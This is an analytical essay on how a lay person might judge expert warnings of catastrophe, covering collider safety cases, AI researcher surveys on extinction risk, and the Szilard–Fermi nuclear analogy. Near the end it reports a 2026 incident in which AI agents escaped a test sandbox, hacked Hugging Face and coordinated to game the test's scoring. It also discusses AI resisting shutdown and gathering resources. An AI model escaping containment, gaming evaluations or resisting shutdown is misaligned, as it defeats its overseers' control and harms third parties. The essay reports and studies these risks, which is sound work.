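One objection to the formula is that it could justify banning anything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism connects pencils with the end of the world, so not dropping one is just as likely to cause a disaster as dropping it. They also consider that their own method could be wrong. Even if there is a 90% chance that it is and the report's one in a billion is right, the remaining 10% still raises the risk to about one in 10 million.

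A more serious difficulty is estimating the third column of the table, the risk if the argument is flawed. Most flawed arguments for safety are about things that are safe anyway. Changing this figure from one in a thousand to one in a million removes nearly all of the extra risk, and there is often little evidence for choosing one figure over the other. The formula is useful for showing that a tiny calculated risk shouldn't be taken at face value, but much less useful for producing a better estimate.

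### Colliders and cosmic rays

Particle colliders smash particles together at close to the speed of light. Before Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York opened one in 2000, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* considered three ways the collider might destroy the earth. It might make a black hole that swallowed the planet, or a "strangelet", a speck of hypothetical matter that converts ordinary nuclei into more of itself. Or it might tip empty space into a lower-energy state, a change that would spread outwards and destroy everything in its path.

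People raised the same fears about the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN's answer relied on cosmic rays, particles from space that have been hitting the earth since it formed. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that a cosmic-ray proton needs about 10<sup>17</sup> electron volts to match a collision between two of the LHC's protons. More than 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> cosmic rays at or above that energy have struck the earth. About 10<sup>17</sup> collisions were expected in each of the LHC's two main detectors over its lifetime, so cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of the whole LHC programme on earth about 100,000 times.

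This is a quantitative version of Rutherford's "ancient planet" argument, and it has a similar weakness. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost standing still, so whatever the collision makes flies on at high speed and might pass straight through the earth. Two LHC protons meet head-on, so something they made, such as a black hole, could be slow enough to stay, and it might be dangerous even if a fast one is harmless.

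Ellis and colleagues therefore added other arguments. Physicists expect tiny black holes to evaporate almost at once by giving off Hawking radiation, though nobody has detected this radiation directly. If they didn't evaporate, most would carry an electric charge, and the earth or the sun would have stopped the charged ones that cosmic rays made. A stable black hole with no charge might pass through the earth, but it would get stuck in a white dwarf or a neutron star, which are far denser. Any black hole that could destroy the earth quickly would have destroyed such stars long ago, but astronomers see many old ones.

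The earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because nobody would be here to notice if it had been destroyed. Ord and colleagues point out that Brookhaven's collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected its safety case for this in 2005. Their revised estimate of the risk was still below one in a trillion per year, so the safety case's conclusion held despite the flaw. The survival of white dwarfs is better evidence about black holes, because astronomers would still be here if one had disappeared.

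### Who checked the checkers?

Four of the five people who wrote the LHC safety report worked at CERN. According to CERN (2008), five outside scientists, including the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft, then examined it in detail. They belonged to CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, a group of 20 external scientists that advises the laboratory, and the full committee unanimously endorsed their findings. Journals also reviewed and accepted the papers behind the report. In the *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*, the reviewers added that the white-dwarf argument would need more work before it could cover much more powerful colliders, which suggests they weren't only trying to reassure the public.

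Critics weren't convinced. Physics World reported that Walter Wagner, who had trained as a nuclear physicist, and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii to stop the LHC from starting. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) points out that physicists never published a probability for a black-hole disaster, although Michelangelo Mangano, one of the report's authors, gave a figure of less than 10<sup>-40</sup> at a conference. No argument can justify that much confidence, because the chance that the argument contains a mistake is far larger than that.

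Ord and colleagues thought the safety report shouldn't settle the question. As an illustration, they set an acceptable limit of 1,000 expected deaths in a world of 6.5 billion people. If the report's argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to stay within that limit. They said assuming a figure that low without a substantive argument would be overly bold.

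The reviewers' report contains at least the start of an argument that the risk is low. For a black hole to threaten the earth, space would need extra dimensions of a very particular kind. Black holes would also have to fail to evaporate, yet still lose their charge by a process that depends on nearly the same physics as evaporation. A mistake about white dwarfs wouldn't make any of these conditions true. A probability below 0.15% therefore seems reasonable, though this is a judgement about physics that a lay person would have to take partly on trust.

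The public had better reasons to trust CERN in 2008 than to trust the bomb's designers in 1945. In both cases physicists relied mostly on well-tested physics and described how the catastrophe would happen, so others could look for the step where the mechanism failed. But CERN also had a natural test on a huge scale, and it published its argument so that hostile readers could try to find flaws in it. The bomb's designers had no comparable test for air heated by a nuclear explosion, and only people with access to their secret work could review it. Few catastrophic risks can be checked as well as these. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) acknowledges that the probabilities for AI have to come from contested expert judgement.

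Even CERN gave the public a weaker argument than the one it had. Five days before the LHC's first beam, CERN's chief scientific officer said that nature had already run the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on earth "and the planet still exists". That argument leaves out the problem of slow black holes, and anyone who noticed this had to go to the full report to find the argument about white dwarfs that addresses it.

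## What do AI researchers say about catastrophe, and how reliable is their testimony?

AI researchers who warn about extinction can offer a lay person mostly their own judgement, in surveys, interviews and open letters. They have no natural test to appeal to, as CERN had with cosmic rays, and they disagree with each other a great deal.

### What the surveys found

Katja Grace, who wrote the report on Szilard, has led four rounds of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI since 2016. She explains the method in the *FAQ* of AI Impacts, the research group that runs the survey. In 2023 her team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and got 2,778 replies, a response rate of about 15%.

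Each respondent saw one of three randomly assigned questions about extinction. The broadest asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second added "within the next 100 years". The third asked for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. The median answer was 5% for each of the first two questions and 10% for the third.

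Extinction from losing control of AI is one kind of extinction from AI, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. But the higher estimates for the narrower question suggest that researchers were partly reacting to the wording, perhaps because naming a cause made extinction easier to imagine.

Grace's team ran the latest round in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives the main results. The team invited 19,874 people, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The 2023 mean in the table comes from Kauk's *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

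| | 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Median answer to the broadest question | 5% | 10% |
| Mean answer to the broadest question | 16.2% | 18.3% |

Opinion probably shifted less than the doubling of the median suggests. The mean rose by only about two percentage points, and because people tend to answer in round numbers, a median can jump from 5% to 10% when fairly few of them change their minds.

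The answers also varied widely. In 2023 the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles for December 2024 as 1%, 10% and 25%, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything, which leaves a lay person with no consensus to defer to. That is fair if the lay person wants a specific probability, but about three quarters of the respondents gave at least 1%, so most agreed that the risk isn't negligible.

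So few researchers replied that the results may be skewed, since frightened researchers may have been more likely to answer. In December 2024, 51% of respondents put the probability at 10% or more. If people with that view were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, the true share among those invited would be 34%.

Grace thinks a large bias is unlikely. The 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, and 95% of the people who answered any question finished the survey. Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%, as the whole group. This is convincing evidence that campaigners didn't flood the survey, but it doesn't rule out milder kinds of bias, since a researcher who thinks such speculation is pointless has little reason to spend 15 minutes on it. Portfolio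 adds that the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which have been publishing less.

### Did they mean extinction?

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the headlines about the 2023 round, which all reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The question also covered permanent disempowerment, so someone who expected humans to live on indefinitely under machine rule could have answered 30% without expecting anyone to die. Grace admits she doesn't know how respondents divided their probability between the two, but says there is some evidence that literal extinction got only a small part of it.

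*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a catastrophe could kill billions of people without causing extinction, because humans live in many places and some depend much less than others on modern infrastructure. Researchers sometimes use the word "catastrophic" for far smaller disasters. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 out of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed. Their examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, an amount that Hurricane Katrina exceeded.

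According to Portfolio, 83% of the December 2024 respondents thought that AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. In another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Portfolio is right that someone can consistently think extinction fairly likely and worry more about everyday problems. But a person who firmly believed in a 10% chance of losing everything would presumably worry about that more than about deepfakes, so many respondents may not hold their estimates very firmly.

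### Do sceptics know less about the danger?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in AI, mostly academics, after writing to 1,090. He asked how well they knew several ideas from research on AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would find it useful to stay switched on and gather resources. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. (Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which misreads his own table.)

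People who knew these ideas were more worried. For example, 41% of those less familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people) agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 15% of those who knew the idea. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not having read the research.

That could be true, but people who already fear AI have more reason to read about AI safety, just as the people who know the most astrological terms are probably the most likely to believe in astrology. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was also weak, at −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Field also asked his respondents to read a short passage, in most cases a warning about AI or technology, and their opinions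 hardly changed. A few minutes' reading doesn't give someone knowledge of a field, but if unfamiliarity were the main cause of scepticism, one would expect opinions to change a bit more.

The safety researchers, no more than about ten people, in turn knew less than the others about some standard methods of machine learning.

Field sorts his respondents into those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent, but many were in between. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

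### The public warnings

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Academics, politicians and the heads of AI companies signed it. It included no probability or argument, so a lay person could learn from it only that the signatories took the risk seriously.

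The warnings of September 2026 were blunter. Jacob Coxon resigned after three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", though he also said that nobody knows how to estimate it (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports a similar figure from a safety researcher still working at Anthropic. The safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly "in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

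*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two higher estimates, from Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Each of these figures is an estimate of something slightly different.

| Who | Estimate | Of what | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median respondent, December 2024 | 10% | Extinction, or equally permanent and severe disempowerment | No date |
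| Hinton | About 10% | AI killing all humans | Within ten years |
| Irving | About 50% | Extinction | No date given |
| Williams (reported) | 70% | Extinction | Within three years, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown |

Williams's condition matters a lot because a commenter on Hanania's article suggests that some optimistic forecasters expect governments to ban or restrict the technology. If so, they could agree with Williams about what would happen without government action and still give a much lower figure.

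### Where the arguments part

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and March 2026. They used language models to break each guest's argument into premises, and two human reviewers checked a sample of 200 arguments and had no reservations about 196. On existential risk they found 209 conclusions, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. They then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for the premises where each pair first diverged.

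About 40% of these basic disagreements were about causes, 26% were about forecasts, and 11% were about values. Only 19% were about present facts, although facts made up 39% of the premises. Fridman chose the guests, and not all of them are AI researchers, so the percentages may not hold for the field. Still, it makes sense that few disagreements were about present facts or values, since both sides can read the same test results and almost everyone opposes extinction.

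Koçak and colleagues use Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy as an example. LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton for work on neural networks, thinks AI will improve gradually enough for people to correct its faults. He expects people's own AI assistants to block any AI built to manipulate them, the way spam filters block junk email. He also argues that nobody will keep a decisive lead, because breakthroughs spread quickly, and that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies.

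Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, compares permanently controlling a superintelligence to building a perpetual motion machine. He argues that the most complex software ever written would have to run without a single bug for a century or more while the system rewrote itself, and that there would be no second attempt if a failure caused extinction.

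A lay person can find a weak step in both LeCun's argument and Yampolskiy's. LeCun's history of countermeasures includes only disasters that people survived, so it can't show that they would survive one that leaves no time to respond. Yampolskiy demands zero bugs, but survival requires only that no bug be fatal, and people fly safely every day in aircraft with imperfect software. The real disagreement is over whether a highly capable AI would turn small faults into fatal ones, and no outsider can settle that by logic alone.

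Other sceptics raise different objections. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that language models will lead to general intelligence, but he has also called for strict regulation because he thinks unreliable AI can do serious harm. Timnit Gebru and others object that talk of extinction distracts from present problems such as misinformation and biased systems. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, the philosophers Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reply that nobody has shown this. Investment in AI soared while people were talking about extinction, but the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, but readers can check the reply without trusting him. Even if talk of extinction does distract from present problems, the danger of extinction could still be real.

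### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have probably made the best sceptical case about estimates of the probability of extinction from AI. In a 2024 essay, they argue that these estimates lack the basis that other forecasts have. An insurer can count past car accidents, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of motion. With AI there are no past cases similar enough to count and no accepted theory to calculate from, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, which a percentage makes look more exact than it is. Testing forecasters on other questions doesn't help much, because the usual scoring rules barely penalise someone who habitually exaggerates very small risks. They conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on these probabilities and should prefer measures that make sense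 across a wide range of them.

In reply to a similar objection, Grace says that governments can't avoid guessing, because a decision to rush ahead with a technology also relies on a guess about its harms. She adds that even unreliable answers are enough to show that some people who work in AI are worried about extinction, though people had often assumed that none were. She thinks the figures are rough and that people should respond by studying the problem, not by acting on the exact numbers.

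Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should use a 10% chance of catastrophe in a calculation as if it had been measured. But their argument, that such estimates are based on neither past cases nor an accepted theory, applies equally to someone who is sure the chance is 0.01%.

### How many independent witnesses?

Kauk asked 241 language models the survey's broadest question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the human researchers gave. The models mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Kauk concludes that the answers plausibly reflect an average of what humans have written, so their agreement with the survey is almost no additional evidence for its results.

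Human researchers also copy other people's views, though less faithfully. Only about 10% of the 2023 respondents had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The others may well have taken their estimates from the same few famous colleagues, books and news stories. The 2023 and 2024 rounds also drew on the same conferences and journals, so the later survey is closer to a repeat measurement than to independent evidence.

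Interviews with insiders are even less independent. In 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, published conversations with 12 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found them through its own contacts, that people with something to say were most likely to accept, and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. One of the 12, Jeffrey Ladish, runs Palisade. Palisade acknowledges that the sample isn't representative. The interviews help explain why some insiders worry, but a lay person can't infer from them how many do.

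Still, the concern isn't confined to one social circle. The survey included people in many countries who had hardly thought about the subject, and their median estimate matched that of the other respondents. Nobody knows how many of them formed their estimates independently.

### What do their credentials cover?

Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Hinton and Bengio think AI could destroy humanity, and LeCun doesn't. A lay person who judges experts by their prizes would find a two-to-one majority for Hinton and Bengio's view, but that majority would reverse if either of them changed his mind.

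*The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, a forum post, considers how much their achievements should count. All three backed neural networks when most of the field preferred other methods, and turned out to be right. But they were right partly for the wrong reason, because they liked neural networks for resembling the brain, which probably isn't why the networks work so well. They had also done little of the recent work on the most advanced models. The post recommends giving their opinions more weight than most people's, but less than a leading physicist's opinion about a bomb, because no one is a real expert on what happens next in AI.

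That seems right, and it applies even more to ordinary researchers. In the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one reader doubted that so many people could all be experts, and another replied that the survey was never meant to find experts on risk. Someone who publishes on image recognition knows a lot about how engineers train AI systems and why those systems fail. That knowledge helps them judge whether highly capable AI is possible and how hard it is to control, but not whether governments would intervene in time or whether a virus could reach every island.

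Safety researchers have thought about more of these links, but many were worried before they entered the field. Survey respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures than the rest, which is mildly reassuring about the survey's reliability.

### Who gains from a warning?

Critics often say that AI companies talk about extinction to advertise how powerful their products are. A company might also do so in the hope of rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade that people should be suspicious of what she says because an AI laboratory pays her.

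Her candour is a point in her favour, but a listener can't tell from it which way to adjust. Staff who own shares in an AI company lose money if a warning leads to a ban and may gain if it attracts investors. Safety researchers have a different interest, since their jobs exist because people think the danger is real. Coxon's warning is more informative because he gave up a job helping to train the models, work that would be in demand whether or not they were dangerous. Hinton left Google in 2023 and said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this would affect the company. A resignation is good evidence that someone means what they say but much weaker evidence that they are right, because sincere people also resign over mistaken beliefs.

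Many people find it suspicious that someone would keep building a technology they think might kill everyone. Competition explains some of this behaviour. Coxon says that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first". Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, says he would leave if he didn't think his work reduced that chance. These explanations could be true, but someone who wanted to keep a well-paid and interesting job would also give them. Irving told Reuters that companies exaggerate the need to coordinate, and that any of them could simply stop.

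The sceptics have interests too. LeCun ran AI research at Facebook for years, and Nick Clegg was in charge of Meta's global affairs when he dismissed predictions about AI's future abilities as speculative. The AI company Mechanize sponsored Hanania's article on why a lay person can't rely on the experts. Few witnesses on either side are neutral. University researchers with no shares in AI companies and no safety grants come closest, and they are well represented in Grace's surveys.

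### Have they been right before?

AI researchers have no track record of predicting catastrophes, but Grace's survey shows how stable their other forecasts have been. She asks researchers when there will be a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Year of survey | Median date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 2042 |

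Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which researchers expected machines to be able to do every task moved 12 years closer. When the 2024 team asked when machines could take over every occupation, the answer was 2098, 56 years later than for every task. Yet a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. Since researchers' answers to the two questions differ by half a century, they shouldn't expect anyone to rely on the difference between their estimates of 5% and 10%.

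The forecasting panels discussed earlier also found that specialists had underestimated progress. Repeated underestimates are a reason to take earlier dates more seriously, but not in themselves a reason to expect extinction.

### What could anyone check in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to SMARTmania, the two groups found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored and get around it. According to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, the OpenAI researchers running the test didn't know about the break-in at the time, and other AI companies soon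 disclosed similar incidents.

A non-specialist can accept what OpenAI disclosed without trusting anyone's theory of AI, because the company had strong reasons to keep it quiet and outsiders examined what happened. The disclosures support one step in the argument fairly well, since they show that AI systems have taken harmful, unauthorised actions against real companies and that some safeguards failed to stop them. Before then, a sceptic could say that such behaviour had appeared only in artificial tests.

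The incidents are much weaker evidence about extinction. The agents were trying to do well in a test, and nobody has reported that they wanted to hurt people or stay in control. Nobody died, and people stopped the attack. Suppose someone gives catastrophe a 5% chance, and thinks such incidents were certain to happen if AI is heading towards catastrophe and 50% likely otherwise, through ordinary carelessness. Their credence in catastrophe should rise to about 9.5%. If they thought the incidents were almost inevitable either way, it should hardly change.

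Researchers answered the survey 19 months before the incidents, so the incidents can't explain the results, though they may have affected opinion since. In December 2024, 34% of respondents wanted AI to develop more slowly over the next five years, and another 34% wanted faster development. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey want to slow or stop the most advanced development. The two surveys asked different questions, so opinion may have changed less than it appears.

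Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slower pace in September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. The Associated Press reported that month that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models. A pause costs money, which makes it better evidence of concern than an essay. But a company could have paused because it feared lawsuits over hacking, without considering human extinction.

LeCun and Yampolskiy can both reconcile the pauses with their arguments. LeCun could say that people noticed a fault and stopped to fix it, which is how he expects AI to become safe. Yampolskiy could reply that this worked because the fault was survivable. A lay person can watch whether such break-ins become rarer as the companies add safeguards. LeCun's position will look much weaker if they don't. Even if they do, Yampolskiy could still say that one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe.

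## How far does the comparison between nuclear physics in 1939 and AI hold?

People who worry about AI often point out that Ernest Rutherford and other eminent scientists of the 1930s doubted that anyone could use atomic energy, and that within twelve years there was a bomb. They conclude that today's doubters could be wrong about AI. Arguments from analogy like this one are easy to make, because any two technologies are alike in some ways, and it takes some care to tell the good ones from the bad.

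### What makes an analogy a good argument?

An argument from analogy starts with two things that are alike in known ways and infers that they are alike in some further way. The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed tests for these arguments in 1966, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains. Her causal condition is that the shared features must be causally connected to the inferred one. Her no-essential-difference condition is that we mustn't already know that the second case lacks the causes that mattered in the first. For example, scientists once reasoned about heat as though it were a flowing fluid. Hesse thought this analogy became unacceptable once they discovered that heat isn't conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluid flow.

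Paul Bartha's 2010 version requires a clear connection between the shared features and the outcome in the first case, and no critical difference that would break that connection in the second. Whether a difference is critical depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw.

Counting similarities can be misleading. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which might suggest that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so it resembled Antarctica less than it does today, but life was probably more likely then because cold makes life harder.

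Eminent experts were wrong about atomic energy, and it turned out to be as dangerous as a few people had feared, but these outcomes had different causes. The experts were wrong because they judged atomic energy by the methods they had, and because none of them expected a large nucleus to split. The bomb was possible because uranium-235 releases more than two neutrons when it splits, and because a government paid for it. AI researchers could easily repeat the experts' mistake, but the properties of uranium have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

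An analogy can also be useful without supporting any particular probability. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning resembled the electricity in his laboratory. Metal points attracted electricity, so he thought they might attract lightning too, and he called for an experiment to find out.

### Russell's moonshine and Yudkowsky's fire alarm

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, used the comparison in a short essay in 2014. Rutherford called atomic power moonshine on 11 September 1933, and Szilard thought of the chain reaction the next day. Russell concluded that when an authority calls something impossible, a new idea may refute the claim within hours. He didn't claim this proved anything about AI. According to *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), a notice from the Cambridge research centre CSER,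 he thought it was enough to have "a convincing argument pointing to a more-than-infinitesimal possibility".

Measuring the gap in hours is a little unfair to Rutherford. Szilard's idea didn't work with any element he tried, and it took another five years to discover fission, nine to produce a chain reaction and almost twelve to build a bomb. Russell is still right that nobody in 1933 could have known it would take twelve years rather than a hundred. Human Journey's *Human Compatible* summarises the argument in his 2019 book that, because sudden breakthroughs are unpredictable, it isn't safe to assume that general AI is impossible or very far away.

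Sceptics also use analogies. Andrew Ng has said that worrying about AI is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replies in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article based on the book, that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, while companies are already putting enormous resources into more capable AI. In Bartha's terms, this is a critical difference. But Russell's own comparison, with an asteroid due to hit the earth in 2069, has a similar weakness. We would start preparing for the asteroid at once because astronomers could calculate its path, and nobody can make a comparable calculation for AI.

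Eliezer Yudkowsky made the nuclear comparison in a 2017 essay on why there will be no "fire alarm" for artificial general intelligence. He describes a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% responded, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works mainly by assuring people that they won't look foolish if they leave. He expects no event to do the same for AI, because people will always be able to argue about what a new result means.

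Yudkowsky argues from history that even leading experts can't tell when a breakthrough is near. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Yudkowsky suspects that AI researchers who say "decades" are mostly reporting how hard the work feels with their current tools. He once asked a panel of famous researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do in the next two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers.

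Yudkowsky expected people to keep fearing ridicule until very shortly before the end. By September 2026, the heads of leading AI companies were saying publicly that development should slow down. Either he was too pessimistic about this or the end is near, and we can't tell which from his argument.

### Was Fermi 90% sure?

Yudkowsky's other main example is Enrico Fermi. He writes that in 1939, three years before overseeing the first chain reaction, Fermi "voiced 90% confidence" that uranium couldn't sustain one. The figure seems to come from subtracting the 10% in Szilard's recollections from 100%. That works if the 10% was for a chain reaction. In Szilard's account, though, the "remote possibility" was that fission might release neutrons and that a chain reaction could then be made, so it isn't entirely clear whether Fermi meant the release of neutrons or the chain reaction.

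The timing matters more. Fermi gave the figure a few weeks after he heard about fission, before anyone at Columbia had detected the neutrons. He had already thought of a chain reaction himself and mentioned it at a private meeting in Washington. After the experiments of March 1939, he briefed the US Navy in the group's first approach to the government. A Navy adviser rang another physicist to ask who Fermi was and whether he was a Fascist, but nothing else came of the briefing.

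Fermi and Szilard then tested uranium in water and were inclined to think that it would sustain a chain reaction. George Placzek, a visiting physicist, explained that they were wrong, because they would have to use less water, and then the uranium would absorb too many neutrons. So within about five months Fermi had gone from too doubtful to too hopeful. The episode is good evidence that an expert's guess is unreliable before anyone has taken a measurement, but poor evidence that experts fail to see a technology coming until it arrives.

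Yudkowsky also says Fermi later thought that useful nuclear power was fifty years away, if it was possible at all, but Yudkowsky admits he didn't keep the citation.

Even a good forecaster can look foolish just before a breakthrough. Someone who rolls a 20-sided die until it shows a one should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before the roll that succeeds. If discoveries arrive in roughly this way, at one roll a year, "about 20 years" is a sensible forecast, even though there is a 10% chance of success within two years. Wright's error may therefore say little about his judgement, but it shows that a listener shouldn't take "fifty years" to mean that nothing will happen before then.

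### A retelling from 2025

Yudkowsky returned to Szilard in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book with Nate Soares. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page in the book's online companion, draws the fairly modest lessons that a person can sometimes see before everyone else that a technology is possible, and that even a renowned expert's first intuition about a drastic change may be wrong. It explicitly rejects the idea that we should worry about every remote possibility that might kill us.

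The history is less careful. The page goes straight from Szilard's idea in 1933 to his quarrel with Fermi in 1939 without mentioning the discovery of fission, and it calls Hitler Germany's "new" chancellor when he had been in power for six years. The 1933 version of the idea had failed, and Fermi was doubting a guess about fission, which had been discovered weeks earlier. A reader of the page would think that he had rejected a sound idea out of hand.

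The page is also wrong that Fermi lost the argument over publication. He gave way at first, but Columbia published in the end.

Some people defend Fermi by saying that he could have reasoned from the fact that the earth had never exploded. The page replies that one can always find a plausible argument against something true. That is correct, but one can also find a plausible argument for something false, so the reply doesn't help us decide whether to believe a warning.

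Critics of the comparison get better material from historians of the bomb than from anything about AI. Alex Wellerstein, who wasn't discussing AI, told Grace that Szilard's patent looks visionary only if you ignore its mistakes. Wellerstein believes the physicists of 1934 had good reasons to turn Szilard away. If he is right, their story isn't a simple case of experts refusing to see the obvious.

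### A number that physicists could measure

In January 1939 the physicists' dispute depended on an existing physical fact, namely whether fission released the extra neutrons a chain reaction needed. A physicist whom Szilard visited in Washington recalled for Web of Stories that nobody yet knew whether it did.

Theory told them exactly what they needed to know. Let *k* be the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to split another nucleus. After *n* steps, one fission has led to

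$$N_n = k^n$$

If *k* is 0.99, an average of about 0.00004 neutrons remain after 1,000 steps for each one at the start, so the reaction has died out. If *k* is 1.01, there are about 21,000. The threshold is exactly 1, and physicists could find out by experiment whether *k* was above or below it.

No such number exists for AI. Researchers can measure how long a task a system can complete or how often it breaks its rules, but they have no accepted theory for predicting the value at which people would lose control. Koçak and colleagues find that Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agree about the current state of the technology and that both consider extinction unacceptable. They disagree about the future, and no one-afternoon experiment like Szilard's could settle that dispute.

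This difference makes warnings about AI weaker than warnings about the bomb were after March 1939, but it also weakens confident reassurance. Rutherford could cite measurements showing that splitting atoms used far more energy than it released, while someone who is sure that AI will stay under control has no comparable measurement. In this respect AI is closer to the physics of 1934, when nobody knew of a process that would work. But researchers can experiment on AI systems every day, whereas Szilard had no suitable element to study.

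### A weapon that works and a machine that doesn't

The physicists feared that a bomb would work as its designers intended. Russell's main fear about AI is that people will give a machine the wrong objective and it will pursue that objective capably, even if that means resisting attempts to switch it off.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks objects that a program clever enough to subvert human society would understand the trouble it was causing. Russell replies that it might understand and carry on anyway, if its objective didn't account for that trouble. They disagree about how future machines will work, and the history of the bomb provides no evidence for either side.

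The difference makes catastrophe less likely in one way, because engineers try to remove faults and customers complain about the ones that remain, whereas nobody on the Manhattan Project wanted to stop the bomb from exploding. It makes catastrophe more likely in another way, because an accident can happen without anyone deciding to cause it. A nuclear bomb does no harm until someone decides to use it, and governments have not used one in war since 1945.

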